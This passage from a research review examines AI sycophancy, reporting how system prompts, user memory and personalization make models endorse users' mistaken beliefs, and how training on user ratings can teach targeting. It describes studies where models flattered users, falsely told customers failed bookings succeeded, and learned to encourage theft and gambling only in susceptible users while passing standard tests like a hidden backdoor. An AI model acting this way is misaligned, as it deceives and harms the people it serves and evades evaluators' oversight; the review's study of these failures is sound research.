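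These results are compatible with persona collapse, because a model's answers can become more varied than usual and still vary less than people's. But neither Yao nor Moon and colleagues tested whether the additional opinions were correct, so the wider range may not include the objection that a mistaken user needs to hear.

### The same situation, eight ways of asking

Users also write part of the prompt. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) measured how much their wording matters by presenting the same situation to nine open-weight models in eight versions. One version was neutral. In six, the user sounded certain, sounded unsure, asked for reassurance, mentioned that other people agreed, mentioned that other people disagreed, or was upset. The eighth asked the model to judge independently.

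The situations came from three collections. The first contained statements that rest on an unsupported assumption, for example about another person's motives, and the model had to agree or disagree. The second contained requests for personal advice. The third contained posts from an online forum whose readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. For these posts, the researchers counted a response as sycophantic if it took the writer's side.

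Huang and colleagues gave each answer a 1 if it was sycophantic and a 0 if it was not. Their sensitivity score for a situation is the share of the 28 possible pairs of framings in which the two answers differ. If s of the eight answers are sycophantic, this share is:

$$\frac{s(8-s)}{28}$$

If one answer out of eight differs from the rest, the score is 0.25, and an even split gives the maximum, 0.57. A model scores 0 if it always sides with the user or if it never does, so a low score does not mean good judgment. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 0.234 on the unsupported statements, close to the 0.25 it would have scored if exactly one framing had changed its answer to each statement.

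The direction of the changes is more informative. The table gives the change in the share of sycophantic answers compared with the neutral version.

| Addition to the neutral version | Unsupported statements | Posts whose writer was in the wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for reassurance | +22.4 points | +15.3 points |
| User is upset | −0.8 points | +5.2 points |
| Request for independent judgment | −19.6 points | −4.2 points |

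A plea for reassurance contains no evidence about whether a statement is true, so the 22-point shift is a fairly pure case of the model adjusting its answer to what the user wants. Two other wordings of the plea shifted answers by almost 20 points on average. Asking for independent judgment worked well on the simple statements but much less well on the moral judgments.

However, Huang and colleagues added that request only to the neutral version, so they did not test whether it would have protected a user who was also asking for reassurance. They also put it in the user's message, and the people who most want agreement are probably the least likely to write it. An operator could instead put it in the system prompt, where it would apply to every user.

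### How far an operator can reduce sycophancy

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) used system prompts to give 13 small open-weight models 275 different characters. Users then stated opinions and asked the model to agree. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed more often, but the average character agreed less often than the plain assistant. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with 36% of the opinions as a plain assistant and 5% on average when playing a character. The researchers detected agreement largely by matching keywords and did not check whether the opinions were right, so less agreement may not mean better advice.

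Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *FIGS*, running eight widely used models through conversations with a simulated user. The user sent five messages and adapted them to the replies, for instance by insisting or citing personal experience. A separate model judged whether the assistant had given unwarranted agreement or praise, or had abandoned a sound position without a good reason. With a baseline system prompt, the models failed in 26% to 64% of the 390 conversations designed to test this. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed most of them.

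A system prompt that put accuracy first lowered every model's failure rate by 24 to 57 percentage points. The share of conversations in which models simply gave in to pressure fell from 33% to 5% on average. The prompt did not make any model stubbornly ignore good new evidence, but none had done so under the baseline prompt either, so this part of the test may have been too easy.

The accuracy prompt had a cost. In another 110 conversations, the judge looked for replies that ignored or distorted what users had shared about their feelings and circumstances, or that overrode their choices. These failures became more common in all eight models. Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a third prompt that asked for both firmness and warmth, and tried it on four of the models. The results for two of them show the trade-off:

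| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash: poor support | GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy | GPT-6 Astra: poor support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Firm and warm | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |

The third prompt avoided most of the downside, but the researchers had tuned it by hand against the same rules the judge applied, so it might do less well elsewhere. They also favored difficult scenarios, which makes the baseline rates higher than they would be in ordinary use.

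Even so, these differences are in judgment as well as manner. Suppose one operator used Gemini 3.8 Flash with the baseline prompt and another used it with the accuracy prompt. By the same calculation as for lenient and strict doctors, if the first product gave way to a user, that user would have at least an 88% chance of getting a firm answer from the second. The corresponding figures for doctors were at least 48% and 60%, but those doctors were actually practising, while researchers wrote both prompts.

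Operators can also deliberately push a model toward sycophancy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) made a strongly sycophantic version of GPT-5.4-mini by instructing it to support the user's position and move toward the user's view after any pushback. Leaving such instructions out may not make a model neutral. To produce a neutral version of GPT-4o, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gave it no instructions about taking sides, then used a second request to the model to remove any remaining validating language.

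An instruction to agree raises γ from the theory section, so two customers of the same product who make opposite mistakes could each be told they are right.

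## Memory experiments: what happens when the model is told who is asking

User memory differs from one customer to the next, unlike an operator's instructions. Researchers have tested whether it makes a model more likely to correct a person's mistake or to go along with it. They gave models profiles of invented people, or notes from earlier conversations, and compared the answers with those the models gave without this information.

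### The user's own profile and someone else's

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tested 14 models on conversations with 953 invented people in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). Each person had a one-paragraph profile and a long record of earlier chats. A language model wrote 3,298 messages, called probes, in these people's voices. Each probe invites the assistant to endorse a claim that it should correct or at least question. In one, a high school student has built a college application essay around the statistic that colleges with gender-inclusive housing have fewer student mental health crises. The essay is due in three days, and the student asks whether this is the right approach. The statistic has no support, and a good reply says so despite the deadline.

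Every model answered the probes under 13 conditions. In the baseline condition, it received only the probe. In others, the system prompt contained either the user's profile (matched) or the profile of someone chosen to differ as much as possible in age, gender, occupation, politics and race (mismatched). Ten conditions put a conversation of about 32,000 tokens before the probe. A grading model, given notes on whether each claim deserved agreement, counted the replies that wrongly endorsed a claim or wrongly left it unchallenged. The table gives the change in this rate of inappropriate agreement.

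| Added before the probe | Change from baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +6.97 |
| A very different person's profile | +0.35 (not significant) |
| A conversation about math, science and coding | −1.45 |
| The user's own earlier conversations | +1.7 |
| A different person's conversations | +2.2 |
| The user's profile, then the math and science conversation | +2.42 |
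| The user's profile, then the user's own conversations | +3.53 |

The most important finding is that replies moved toward the user's claim only when the profile described the person making it. The mismatched profile may well have changed many individual replies, but those changes did not favor the claim on average. If any personal description disturbed the model's answers at random, both profiles would have had much the same effect. The matching profile therefore produced user-aligned variation, rather than the arbitrary variation seen with the mismatched one.

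On average, the matched profile raised inappropriate agreement from about 22% of replies to 29%, which cut the number of acceptable replies by about 9%. The rate rose in all 14 models, but by very different amounts. Claude 4.6 Opus almost never agreed inappropriately, and the profile added only 0.3 percentage points. GPT-4o Mini's rate rose 21.4 points, from about 41% to 62%.

A model's behavior without a profile was a poor guide to how much the profile would affect it. With no profile, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed inappropriately 24% of the time, compared with 48% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet adding the profile raised the newer model's rate by about 9 points and the older one's by only 2. A developer who tested only with memory switched off would have missed these increases.

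Other people's conversations raised agreement slightly more than the user's own did, so part of the effect doesn't depend on who the user is. A model that has just been helping with emails and personal problems seems to agree more readily with whatever comes next. Even a conversation in which only about a tenth of the text was personal raised agreement by 2.4 points, more than a full conversation of the user's own did. This still doesn't help a mistaken user, because it raises the pull of the user's belief on the answer (γ in the theory section) for every user.

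The profile lost influence as the conversation grew longer. It added 6.97 points when it came directly before the probe, 3.87 when the math and science conversation came in between, and 1.82 when the user's own chats did. Distance from the probe may weaken the profile's effect, and the user's own chats may already contain much of the same information. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the condition with the largest effect most resembles a session in which an assistant has just loaded a user's profile and is receiving its first question.

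Even before models were told anything about the user, they agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the message signaled that the user did not want to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% when the user seemed open to criticism. The average effect of adding a user profile did not depend on whether the mistake would have serious consequences.

Several features of the design probably exaggerate the effect. The model that wrote the probes picked out a detail in each person's profile that would make disagreement awkward, such as expertise in a neighboring field or a political identity, so the matched profile contained that detail. The grader was also somewhat strict. It agreed with the majority of three human raters on 275 of 299 replies, and in the other 24 it found inappropriate agreement where the majority did not. This affects the comparison between conditions less than the rates themselves,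 since the same grader scored every condition. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might have changed the results in either direction.

### How a passing mistake becomes a memory

The student's profile contained nothing about housing policy. User memory can also store the mistaken belief itself, and *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called MIST to measure what happens when it does.

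The researchers began with 398 science and medical questions from existing tests and 200 moral scenarios in which crowd workers had largely agreed on the right action. For each one, a language model generated a misconception that would lead to a particular wrong answer. Two copies of a model then acted out a short conversation in which a user voiced the misconception and an assistant replied. Next, a memory system saved short notes about the conversation. The three systems tested, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, are commercial products that developers can attach to any model. Finally, a model received the notes as a bulleted list, followed by the original question.

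Suppose the patient with the cough says that an antibiotic cured last winter's cough, and the assistant explains that most coughs clear up on their own. A memory system might save "User finds antibiotics effective for coughs" and omit the explanation. When the patient asks about antibiotics again, the model receives the belief without the correction.

Bensal and colleagues measured sycophancy as follows. They took the questions that a model had answered correctly with no context, and counted how often it switched to the specific wrong answer that the misconception supported. For comparison, they also gave the model the full conversation in place of the notes. These are the rates for GPT-5.2:

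| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone, asked again | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The first row shows the effect of chance, which is small. On the moral scenarios, which offered two options, Mem0's notes lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy to 55.7%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. The effect on science and medicine was only a few points. A model may treat a note about someone's values as a guide to which values it should apply, but the correct answer to a chemistry question is the same whatever the notes contain.

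Notes could do more harm than the full conversation because they leave something out, or because of how the model receives them. Bensal and colleagues varied both. Combining their results for the moral scenarios, averaged over the three memory systems, gives this comparison:

| | Presented as earlier dialogue | Presented as memories |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 5.7% | 21.4% |
| Extracted notes | 20.0% | 31.2% |

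The paper identifies the extraction of notes as the main reason memory misleads the model, but on these figures presentation matters about as much. The same conversation misled the model almost four times as often when it was presented under the heading of memories. On the science and medical questions, extraction did have the larger effect.

Extraction seems to increase sycophancy by discarding the assistant's side of the conversation. When the assistant had criticized the misconception instead of supporting it, sycophancy on the moral scenarios fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, which keeps some of what the assistant said. It barely changed with Mem0, which relies mainly on the user's words, going from 43.7% to 42.1%. When the user conceded the point, the rate dropped to between 6% and 7% in all three systems. A correction therefore survives in memory mostly if the user explicitly accepts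 it. If the user stays unconvinced, their old belief will come up again without the objection. Shortening alone doesn't explain the effect, since summaries of many different lengths produced only 57% as much sycophancy as the extracted notes on the moral scenarios, and 45% as much on the others.

Memory also helped users who were right. When the user's stated belief was correct and the model had at first been wrong, the stored notes led it to the right answer in about 87% of moral scenarios and about 40% of science and medical questions. With the full conversation instead of notes, the figures were 72% and 40%. These models follow the user whether the user is right or wrong, so whether memory improves advice depends on how often the stored beliefs are true.

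### Fewer options, and a test that reverses the preference

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a test called PRISK to separate the effects of profiles and memories. They ran 13 models with neither, with only one, and with both. The profiles listed ten attributes, including health, emotional state and preferences. The memories were conversations on related subjects that did not contain the answer.

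They scored three things from 0 to 100, with higher scores being better. Relevance is high if the reply leaves out personal details that the question does not call for. To score useful options, the researchers pooled the suggestions that models had made to 50 personas for each of 100 advice questions, about 20 suggestions per question, and marked the ones that would help a given person. The score is the share of these that the person's own answer included. Resistance to sycophancy is high if the reply drifts little from a general answer toward the user's preferences. The averages over all 13 models, calculated from their results, are:

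| Score | No personal information | Profile | Memory | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
| Useful options | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

The loss of useful options may be the hardest effect for users to detect, because they might recognize flattery but can't see what an answer left out. The missing options also varied with gender, age and physical health in ways that Wang and colleagues connect to stereotypes. Some of the loss may be harmless, because an answer that focuses on three good suggestions scores lower than one that lists fifteen.

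The sycophancy score has a similar weakness. It counts drift toward the user's preferences as a fault, although people want some of that drift from a personal assistant, and the researchers say the right amount depends on the product. The fall of 62 points is therefore not comparable with the 7 points at Meta, where a reply counted against the model only if the claim did not deserve agreement.

One follow-up test avoids this problem and comes close to measuring γ directly. Wang and colleagues kept the question the same but reversed the preference in the user's profile. The answer switched sides in 94.8% of cases. In those cases, the model would have supported both of two people who asked the same question but had opposite preferences. The figure probably does not apply to ordinary questions, because the analysis concentrated on queries that had already produced sycophantic answers.

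Much of the sycophancy did not depend on a particular profile, though. The team retested 1,000 such queries under 20 personalization conditions and found a general tendency to agree in 57.8% of them and a bias specific to one profile in only 5.5%. As with the strangers' conversations at Meta, any personal material seems to make some models more accommodating.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a different set of memories. The study ran six models with several memory systems on 1,700 test items written for 20 users with long conversation histories. Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26% to 61%, and elaborate systems that summarized the user's character tended to do worse than simple retrieval. On questions containing a factual error related to the user's profile, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting the error fell from 81 to between 38 and 44.

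The team also found a possible reason. Memory systems returned old notes even when they were irrelevant to the question, and the models gave each token of memory at least twice as much attention as each token of the question. Attention measures how strongly one part of the input influences the computation on another. The high attention fits the other results but does not prove that the notes caused the errors.

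### Remedies

If notes mislead because they omit the assistant's objections, restoring the objections should help. Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0, the system with the most consistent problem. The first added a warning that memories may record opinions or misconceptions, the second extracted notes from the assistant's messages as well as the user's, and the third replaced the notes with a summary of both sides of the conversation. They also checked that the system could still answer questions about past conversations.

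| Version of Mem0 | Sycophancy: science and medicine | Sycophancy: moral scenarios | Accuracy about past conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.3% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning added | 2.4% | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's messages included | 2.2% | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summary of both sides | 1.3% | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summary worked best and did not reduce recall, so a developer can build an assistant that both remembers and disagrees. Even so, its 12.8% rate is about twice the rate with the full conversation. The researchers do not recommend it for real products yet, because it has no way to reconcile new information with old summaries, and contradictions would build up over months of use. When the assistant's messages were included, the system often recorded the assistant's correction as something the user believed, so the notes described a person who held both views.

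Filtering out dangerous notes looks less promising. Bensal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from the notes when a model would abandon a correct answer, and most did poorly. The same note about a user's belief can be harmless for one question and misleading for another.

Wang and colleagues instead asked models to consider whether the personal information was necessary before answering, which removed most of the irrelevant details. Claude Haiku 4.5's relevance score rose from 15.6 to 91.0, but its score for useful options rose only from 30.6 to 38.9, far below the 83.0 it had without personal information. On sycophancy, Haiku's score recovered to 42.5, fairly close to its original 52.1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's reached only 34.0, compared with 99.8 originally. An answer can therefore stop mentioning the user's profile and still be shaped by it, which would make the influence harder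 to spot.

The methods Hu and colleagues tested, such as ranking and filtering the retrieved notes or compressing them, also partly reduced the problem, but they often weakened useful personalization. Turning memory off avoids the problem entirely, and Bensal and colleagues think some products would serve their users better without memory.

### When personalization made models push back

Not every experiment found that personal information makes models more compliant. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models on five sets of questions. They wrote 500 personas by randomly combining age, income, education, intelligence and personality, and put one before each question. A separate model then compared the personalized answer with a generic one.

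With a persona, most models became warmer and less direct, but the effect on their judgment depended on the task. On 250 requests for personal advice, the judge found that the personalized answer did more to question the user's framing of the problem in 73% of comparisons. On 250 posts from people whom forum readers had judged to be in the wrong, a persona made no consistent difference to how much blame the model assigned. In debates, where the user simply agreed or disagreed with the model's position, the personalized reply was more open and less confident 70.4% of the time.

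Kelley and Riedl attribute this to the model's role. They suggest that a model acting as an adviser uses what it knows about the user to diagnose the problem, while one acting as a peer uses it to avoid conflict. If they are right, memory could protect people in the situations where they now consult doctors and lawyers.

Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round debates with one model, Qwen3 235B, and counted how often it abandoned its original position. Adding a persona made no significant difference. The model gave in more often when the opponent argued from personal experience, describing family members, feelings and what was at stake. It also gave in more often when a user with a long-term goal, such as saving money, kept asking for permission to do something that would undermine that goal. They count this as a peer setting, but the model was instructed to help a client reach the goal, which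 is much closer to an adviser's job. The adviser's role may therefore be less protective when the client argues back.

The questions with known answers were 999 law and philosophy items from a standard examination. When the user added "I strongly believe the answer is" followed by a wrong option, average accuracy fell by 14 to 15 percentage points. When the model also had a persona, accuracy fell by 15 to 16 points. The persona made no significant difference to how often models accepted the wrong option, except in Mistral Small, which accepted it less often on law questions when it had a persona (57.2% of the time instead of 67.8%).

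These results seem to contradict those from Meta, but the experiments differ in ways that explain much of the gap:

| | Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Kelley and Riedl |
|---|---|---|
| Link between profile and question | Profile of the person for whom the question was written | Random persona |
| Mistaken claim in the message | Unwarranted claim in every probe | None in the advice questions; a wrong answer in the examination |
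| Measure | Whether a reply failed to challenge the claim | Which of two replies did more of something |

The personas were random, so they resemble Meta's mismatched profiles, which also had no clear effect on agreement. On this reading, the exam and forum-post results are unsurprising, because a description of a stranger's personality gives the model no evidence that this user needs a particular answer about contract law.

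The advice questions also lacked a false belief for the model to agree with, which sycophancy requires. Kelley and Riedl had removed the personal background, leaving questions like how to avoid regretting a large purchase. A model told that the user is anxious and careful might reply that the real difficulty is anxiety, and the judge would count this as challenging the user's framing. That could be excellent advice, but it doesn't correct a factual error, as telling a student that the central statistic in an essay is wrong would.

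The judge's preference rate also doesn't measure how much the replies differ, so a rate of 70% could reflect a large difference or a very small one. In the debates, the judge looked for words like "might" and "perhaps", questions, and invitations to discuss, all of which the model can use without giving up its position. This may be why a plain persona made single replies more open but did not make the model change sides more often over ten rounds.

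One disagreement remains. In the debates, even a sentence or two of demographic information softened the reply, while a passage about Washington, D.C. of similar length to a full persona had no effect. At Meta, someone else's profile made almost no difference. These findings could both be correct, because a yes-or-no count of inappropriate agreement would miss a reply that became gentler but still objected. Repeating the examination with profiles of people likely to believe each wrong answer would settle the matter, but neither team did this.

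The evidence so far suggests that personal information is most dangerous when it supports the particular mistake the user is making. Memory retrieval favors such information because it tends to bring back what the user said before on the same subject.

### Whether different people get different facts

Most of the harm measured so far concerns judgments and disputed claims, and the effect is smaller on questions of plain fact. In the tests at Meta, the matched profile raised inappropriate agreement by about 5 points on factual probes, compared with about 12 on probes about the nature of AI, such as whether the model has feelings. Wang and colleagues found that a profile lowered accuracy on standard tests of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge by at most 4.3%, even though the user's identity had no bearing on the answers.

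In *Who's Asking?* (2025), Akpinar, Lee and colleagues ran a broader test of this kind, placing different self-descriptions before about 4,100 questions with short, checkable answers. One question was where the German scientist Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine. The correct answer is the same whether the person asking is a trainee in Aschoff's field, a would-be shipbroker, a reader who believes everything on Wikipedia, or a conspiracy theorist who thinks that powerful institutions have falsified academic records. The researchers report important gaps in the reliability of the six models they tested.

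The choice of personas helps tell the kinds of variation apart. When the model gives the shipbroker a wrong answer, irrelevant text has probably distracted it, and the error may help or hurt anyone. But if it casts doubt on the records when answering the conspiracy theorist, the error matches what that person already believes.

A model can also give different people different facts that are all true. In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 politically relevant topics, repeating each request for 100 personas drawn from a set that represents the US population. They converted the answers into embeddings and measured how similar the lists were between personas. The average similarity was 0.86, ranging from 0.67 for the least consistent model to 0.91 for xAI's Grok-4.

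These scores share a problem with those in the dispute over open-ended answers, because a model that picks its five facts at random would give different lists even to the same person. Banyas and colleagues therefore added a control in which each model answered one persona 100 times. Only the difference between the main score and the control score measures tailoring, so a model's rank on the main score alone is weak evidence of how much it tailors its answers. They conclude that a persona can change the content of an answer as well as its style.

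The test also doesn't show whether the facts favor the asker's side, because a similarity score would be the same whether they did or merely differed from one asker to another. An early version used opposed characters, including an oil executive and a climate activist. If each received five accurate facts that suited their side, a fact-checker would find no error, but neither would see the evidence most likely to change their mind. If the facts merely differed, the two could learn something by comparing their answers.

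### What invented users leave out

Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that their personas express preferences more clearly and uniformly than real users do, and that their figures probably overstate the effect in ordinary use. A real user's memory might hold unrelated details, such as a pet's name, a travel plan and an old remark about antibiotics. The conversations in MIST were also scripted, but a majority of raters found them at least partly believable for 90% of the science conversations and 76% of the moral ones, compared with 94% of a sample of real chats.

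By design, the invented users in Meta's probes also never made a claim that the grader considered valid, so the experiment could detect only the harm from extra agreement. It could not show whether a profile also stops models from contradicting people who are right, as correct memories did in MIST. Nobody can tell whether the 7-point rise is a net loss or gain without knowing how often real users' relevant beliefs are true.

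Commercial products also have rules that these experiments left out, such as Claude's default exclusion of health and politics from memory. These rules could remove some of the most damaging notes before they reach the model, but they might also remove notes that protect a patient, such as the record of a bad drug reaction.

Most of the experiments also ended after a single reply. A real user might notice the flattery and switch memory off, or accept it and return the next day with a firmer belief for the system to store. Jain and colleagues, whose work Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider closest to their own, did use real people's conversations with a model. They found that agreement often increased when models received more of a user's context or a memory profile.

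## Training experiments: what user ratings teach a model about different users

A note about last winter's cough can change a model's answer only if the model has learned to respond to such notes, and it learns this partly from people's ratings. Companies usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then adjust the main model's weights so that its answers score higher with the reward model. They can also train on ordinary users' reactions, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button.

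### One model, many clienteles

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard formula for the ideal result of this training:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Here x is the whole input, y is a possible answer, π_base is the answer's probability before this stage of training, and r is its reward. The number β measures how strongly training favors high rewards, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula applies separately to each input, and the input includes the system prompt, the user memory and the conversation so far. Training can therefore make the same set of weights more likely to agree with some users and more likely to correct others.

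Suppose that before training, a health assistant endorses an unneeded antibiotic in 20% of its answers, regardless of who asks. Among patients who want the drug, half rate agreement one point above a correction, and the other half rate it one point below. The patients who rate agreement higher have a note in memory that they dislike "wait and see" advice. With a β of 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4, for patients with the note, and divides them by 7.4 for the others.

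| Patients | Agreement if the model cannot see the note | Agreement if it can |
|---|---|---|
| Those who reward agreement | 20% | 65% |
| Those who reward correction | 20% | 3% |

Training changes nothing when the model can't see the note, because the two groups' ratings cancel out. When the model can see the note, it learns to almost always correct the patients who welcome correction and usually not to correct those who resent it.

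Two doctors could arrive at the same rates if one had patients who punish refusals and the other had patients who value explanations. But each doctor's habits would come from the reactions of different patients, and a patient the first doctor has agreed with can go to the second. The model receives the note in every new conversation, so the chance of agreement stays at 65%. The European cough study showed that doctors adapt to individual patients too, but they often misjudged what those patients wanted. A model can learn from far more people which cues predict approval.

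### Susceptible users in a simulation

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) first demonstrated that training can produce this kind of targeting. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. In most settings, another copy of the same model played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. Each round of training used the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones, much as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks would be used.

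In a setting called therapy-talk, users described a temptation, such as gambling, smoking or theft. The model also received a short background for each user, formatted like user memory. Some users were "gameable", meaning they would reward the model for encouraging them to give in. Their backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, while the other users' backgrounds suggested independence.

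Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage the harmful behavior in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A small group is enough if the model can recognize its members, because it can then please them without losing approval from anyone else. In one example, a trained model praised a pharmacist's plan to take medication from work and sell it to pay for lottery tickets, and told her how to avoid being noticed.

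Even an arbitrary cue was enough for the model to target gameable users. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the only difference in their backgrounds was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behavior faster than it had from descriptions of gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. Targeting also occurred without memory. When both kinds of user began with identical inputs, the model had to tell them apart during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Switching memory off would therefore make such targeting less precise but would not end it.

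Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm. Mixing in safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but not always. In a setting where a booking tool kept failing, the model originally learned to tell customers that their bookings had succeeded. After training on the filtered data, it learned to talk customers out of booking instead.

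These results depend on simulated users who were designed to reward harmful advice and whose cues were more reliable than real people's would be. They show that a model can learn through training to identify susceptible users, but not how many such users exist or how strongly their real ratings would affect a large commercial model. The same kinds of harm did appear in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

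### Why average tests miss it

Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and a model encourages harmful behavior in 90% of conversations with them and 1% of conversations with everyone else. Its overall rate is 2.8%, but a test that contains no information about users may detect only the 1% rate.

Williams and colleagues also gave their models two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently than before training, and even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before. Adding safety examples improved the scores but didn't remove the harmful behavior in therapy-talk, so a developer could have wrongly concluded from the scores that the model was safer.

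The researchers compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors deliberately, but here ordinary ratings created one, and the trigger was a description of a person. A tester could find it only with inputs that resemble those users' conversations, which outsiders rarely have. Other language models that read such conversations could recognize the open encouragement in therapy-talk but often missed subtler steering.

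### Ratings from real users

Later work with real users has confirmed that training on their reactions can go wrong, but has not yet shown that it singles out susceptible people. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a model to earn more "Love" reactions in a live product. At the strongest setting, these reactions rose by 28% and helpfulness fell by 16%. The model also learned to say a cheerful "Bye!" four times as often as before, in 2.8% of its turns.

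*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), from another team with a live product, helps explain such farewells. Users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, and to skip it after a clarifying question. The share of positive clicks also varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. Reward models could therefore predict approval from the type of conversation rather than from the answer itself. This is the same kind of shortcut as learning that people who like red are easily pleased, except that the cue is an activity rather than a person. The team did not train directly on these predictions and used them only to help rank candidate answers.

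*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of Anthropic's Claude gave above-average thumbs-up rates to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them, for example by encouraging them to hand over their own judgment. A model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably discourage such responses.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favor sycophancy. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong answer or a challenge, and collected 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On roughly 30% to 40% of these prompts, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score. The researchers then drew several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more answers, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher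 and fell on the others.

When training pressure is weak, their formula for the change in the probability of agreement is approximately:

$$\Delta p \approx \beta\,p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{correct}})$$

Here p is the probability of agreement before training, and the last term is the gap between the average rewards. If p is 0.5, p(1 − p) is 0.25, but if p is 0.01, it is about 0.01. The same reward gap therefore has roughly 25 times as much effect when the model is undecided as when it is confident that the user is wrong. This may be one reason memory had less effect on chemistry questions than on moral judgments.

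The theory also shows how ratings can teach a model to match its answers to each user's opinion, even if no rater favors a particular opinion. If raters like answers that support whatever the user has said, the reward can favor agreement with both sides of the same dispute. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because someone with a mistaken belief then also rates the correction, but they have not tested this. They also derive a remedy that reduces the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, but it requires a reliable way to detect such agreement.

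### A reward model for each user

Some researchers want training to reflect individual preferences more closely. An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score whoever asked, unless the input reveals something about them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods, most of which add the user's identity, u, to the reward model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2\mid x,u)=\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1,u)-r(x,y_2,u)\bigr)$$

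The function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. The simplest method trains a separate reward model on each person's choices. Other methods train one model for everyone and give it a code representing the user, or retrieve the user's earlier choices when scoring a new answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that most people rate too few answers to train a separate model for each of them, so many methods describe each user with a few numbers estimated from a handful of choices.

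Separate reward models worked well in these tests, and the best shared method predicted preferences up to 6% better. But personalization lowered scores on tests of safety and reasoning by as much as 20%. The datasets had only five to eight users each, and most of the users were artificial. In the one dataset with human raters, who compared summaries of online posts, the majority's choice matched each person's own choice 81% to 87% of the time, which left little for personalization to improve.

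An individual reward model would train the AI model on one user's ratings alone. With a shared reward model, a user who dislikes corrections still benefits from the ratings of people who appreciate them. Individual reward models remove this protection, although they could also lead the AI model to give more criticism to a user who consistently rates it highly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* warns that personalization can reinforce people's existing views, and reports calls to limit it.

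These methods do not always personalize as intended. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how one leading method can ignore the numbers that represent each user and apply a single reward to everyone, which overlooks minority preferences. A single reward would fail someone with unusual but reasonable tastes, but it might protect someone who wants to hear that they are right. Research on personalization continues, and *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) describes a method meant to infer individual rewards even when the data do not identify the raters.

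### What preference data and grading rules reward

If most people preferred agreement, the data used to train reward models should show it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, whose user-profile tests appear in the previous section, also examined three collections of human choices between answers. They graded how strongly each answer agreed with the user, then checked whether people had chosen the one that agreed more.

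| Collection | Who chose | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
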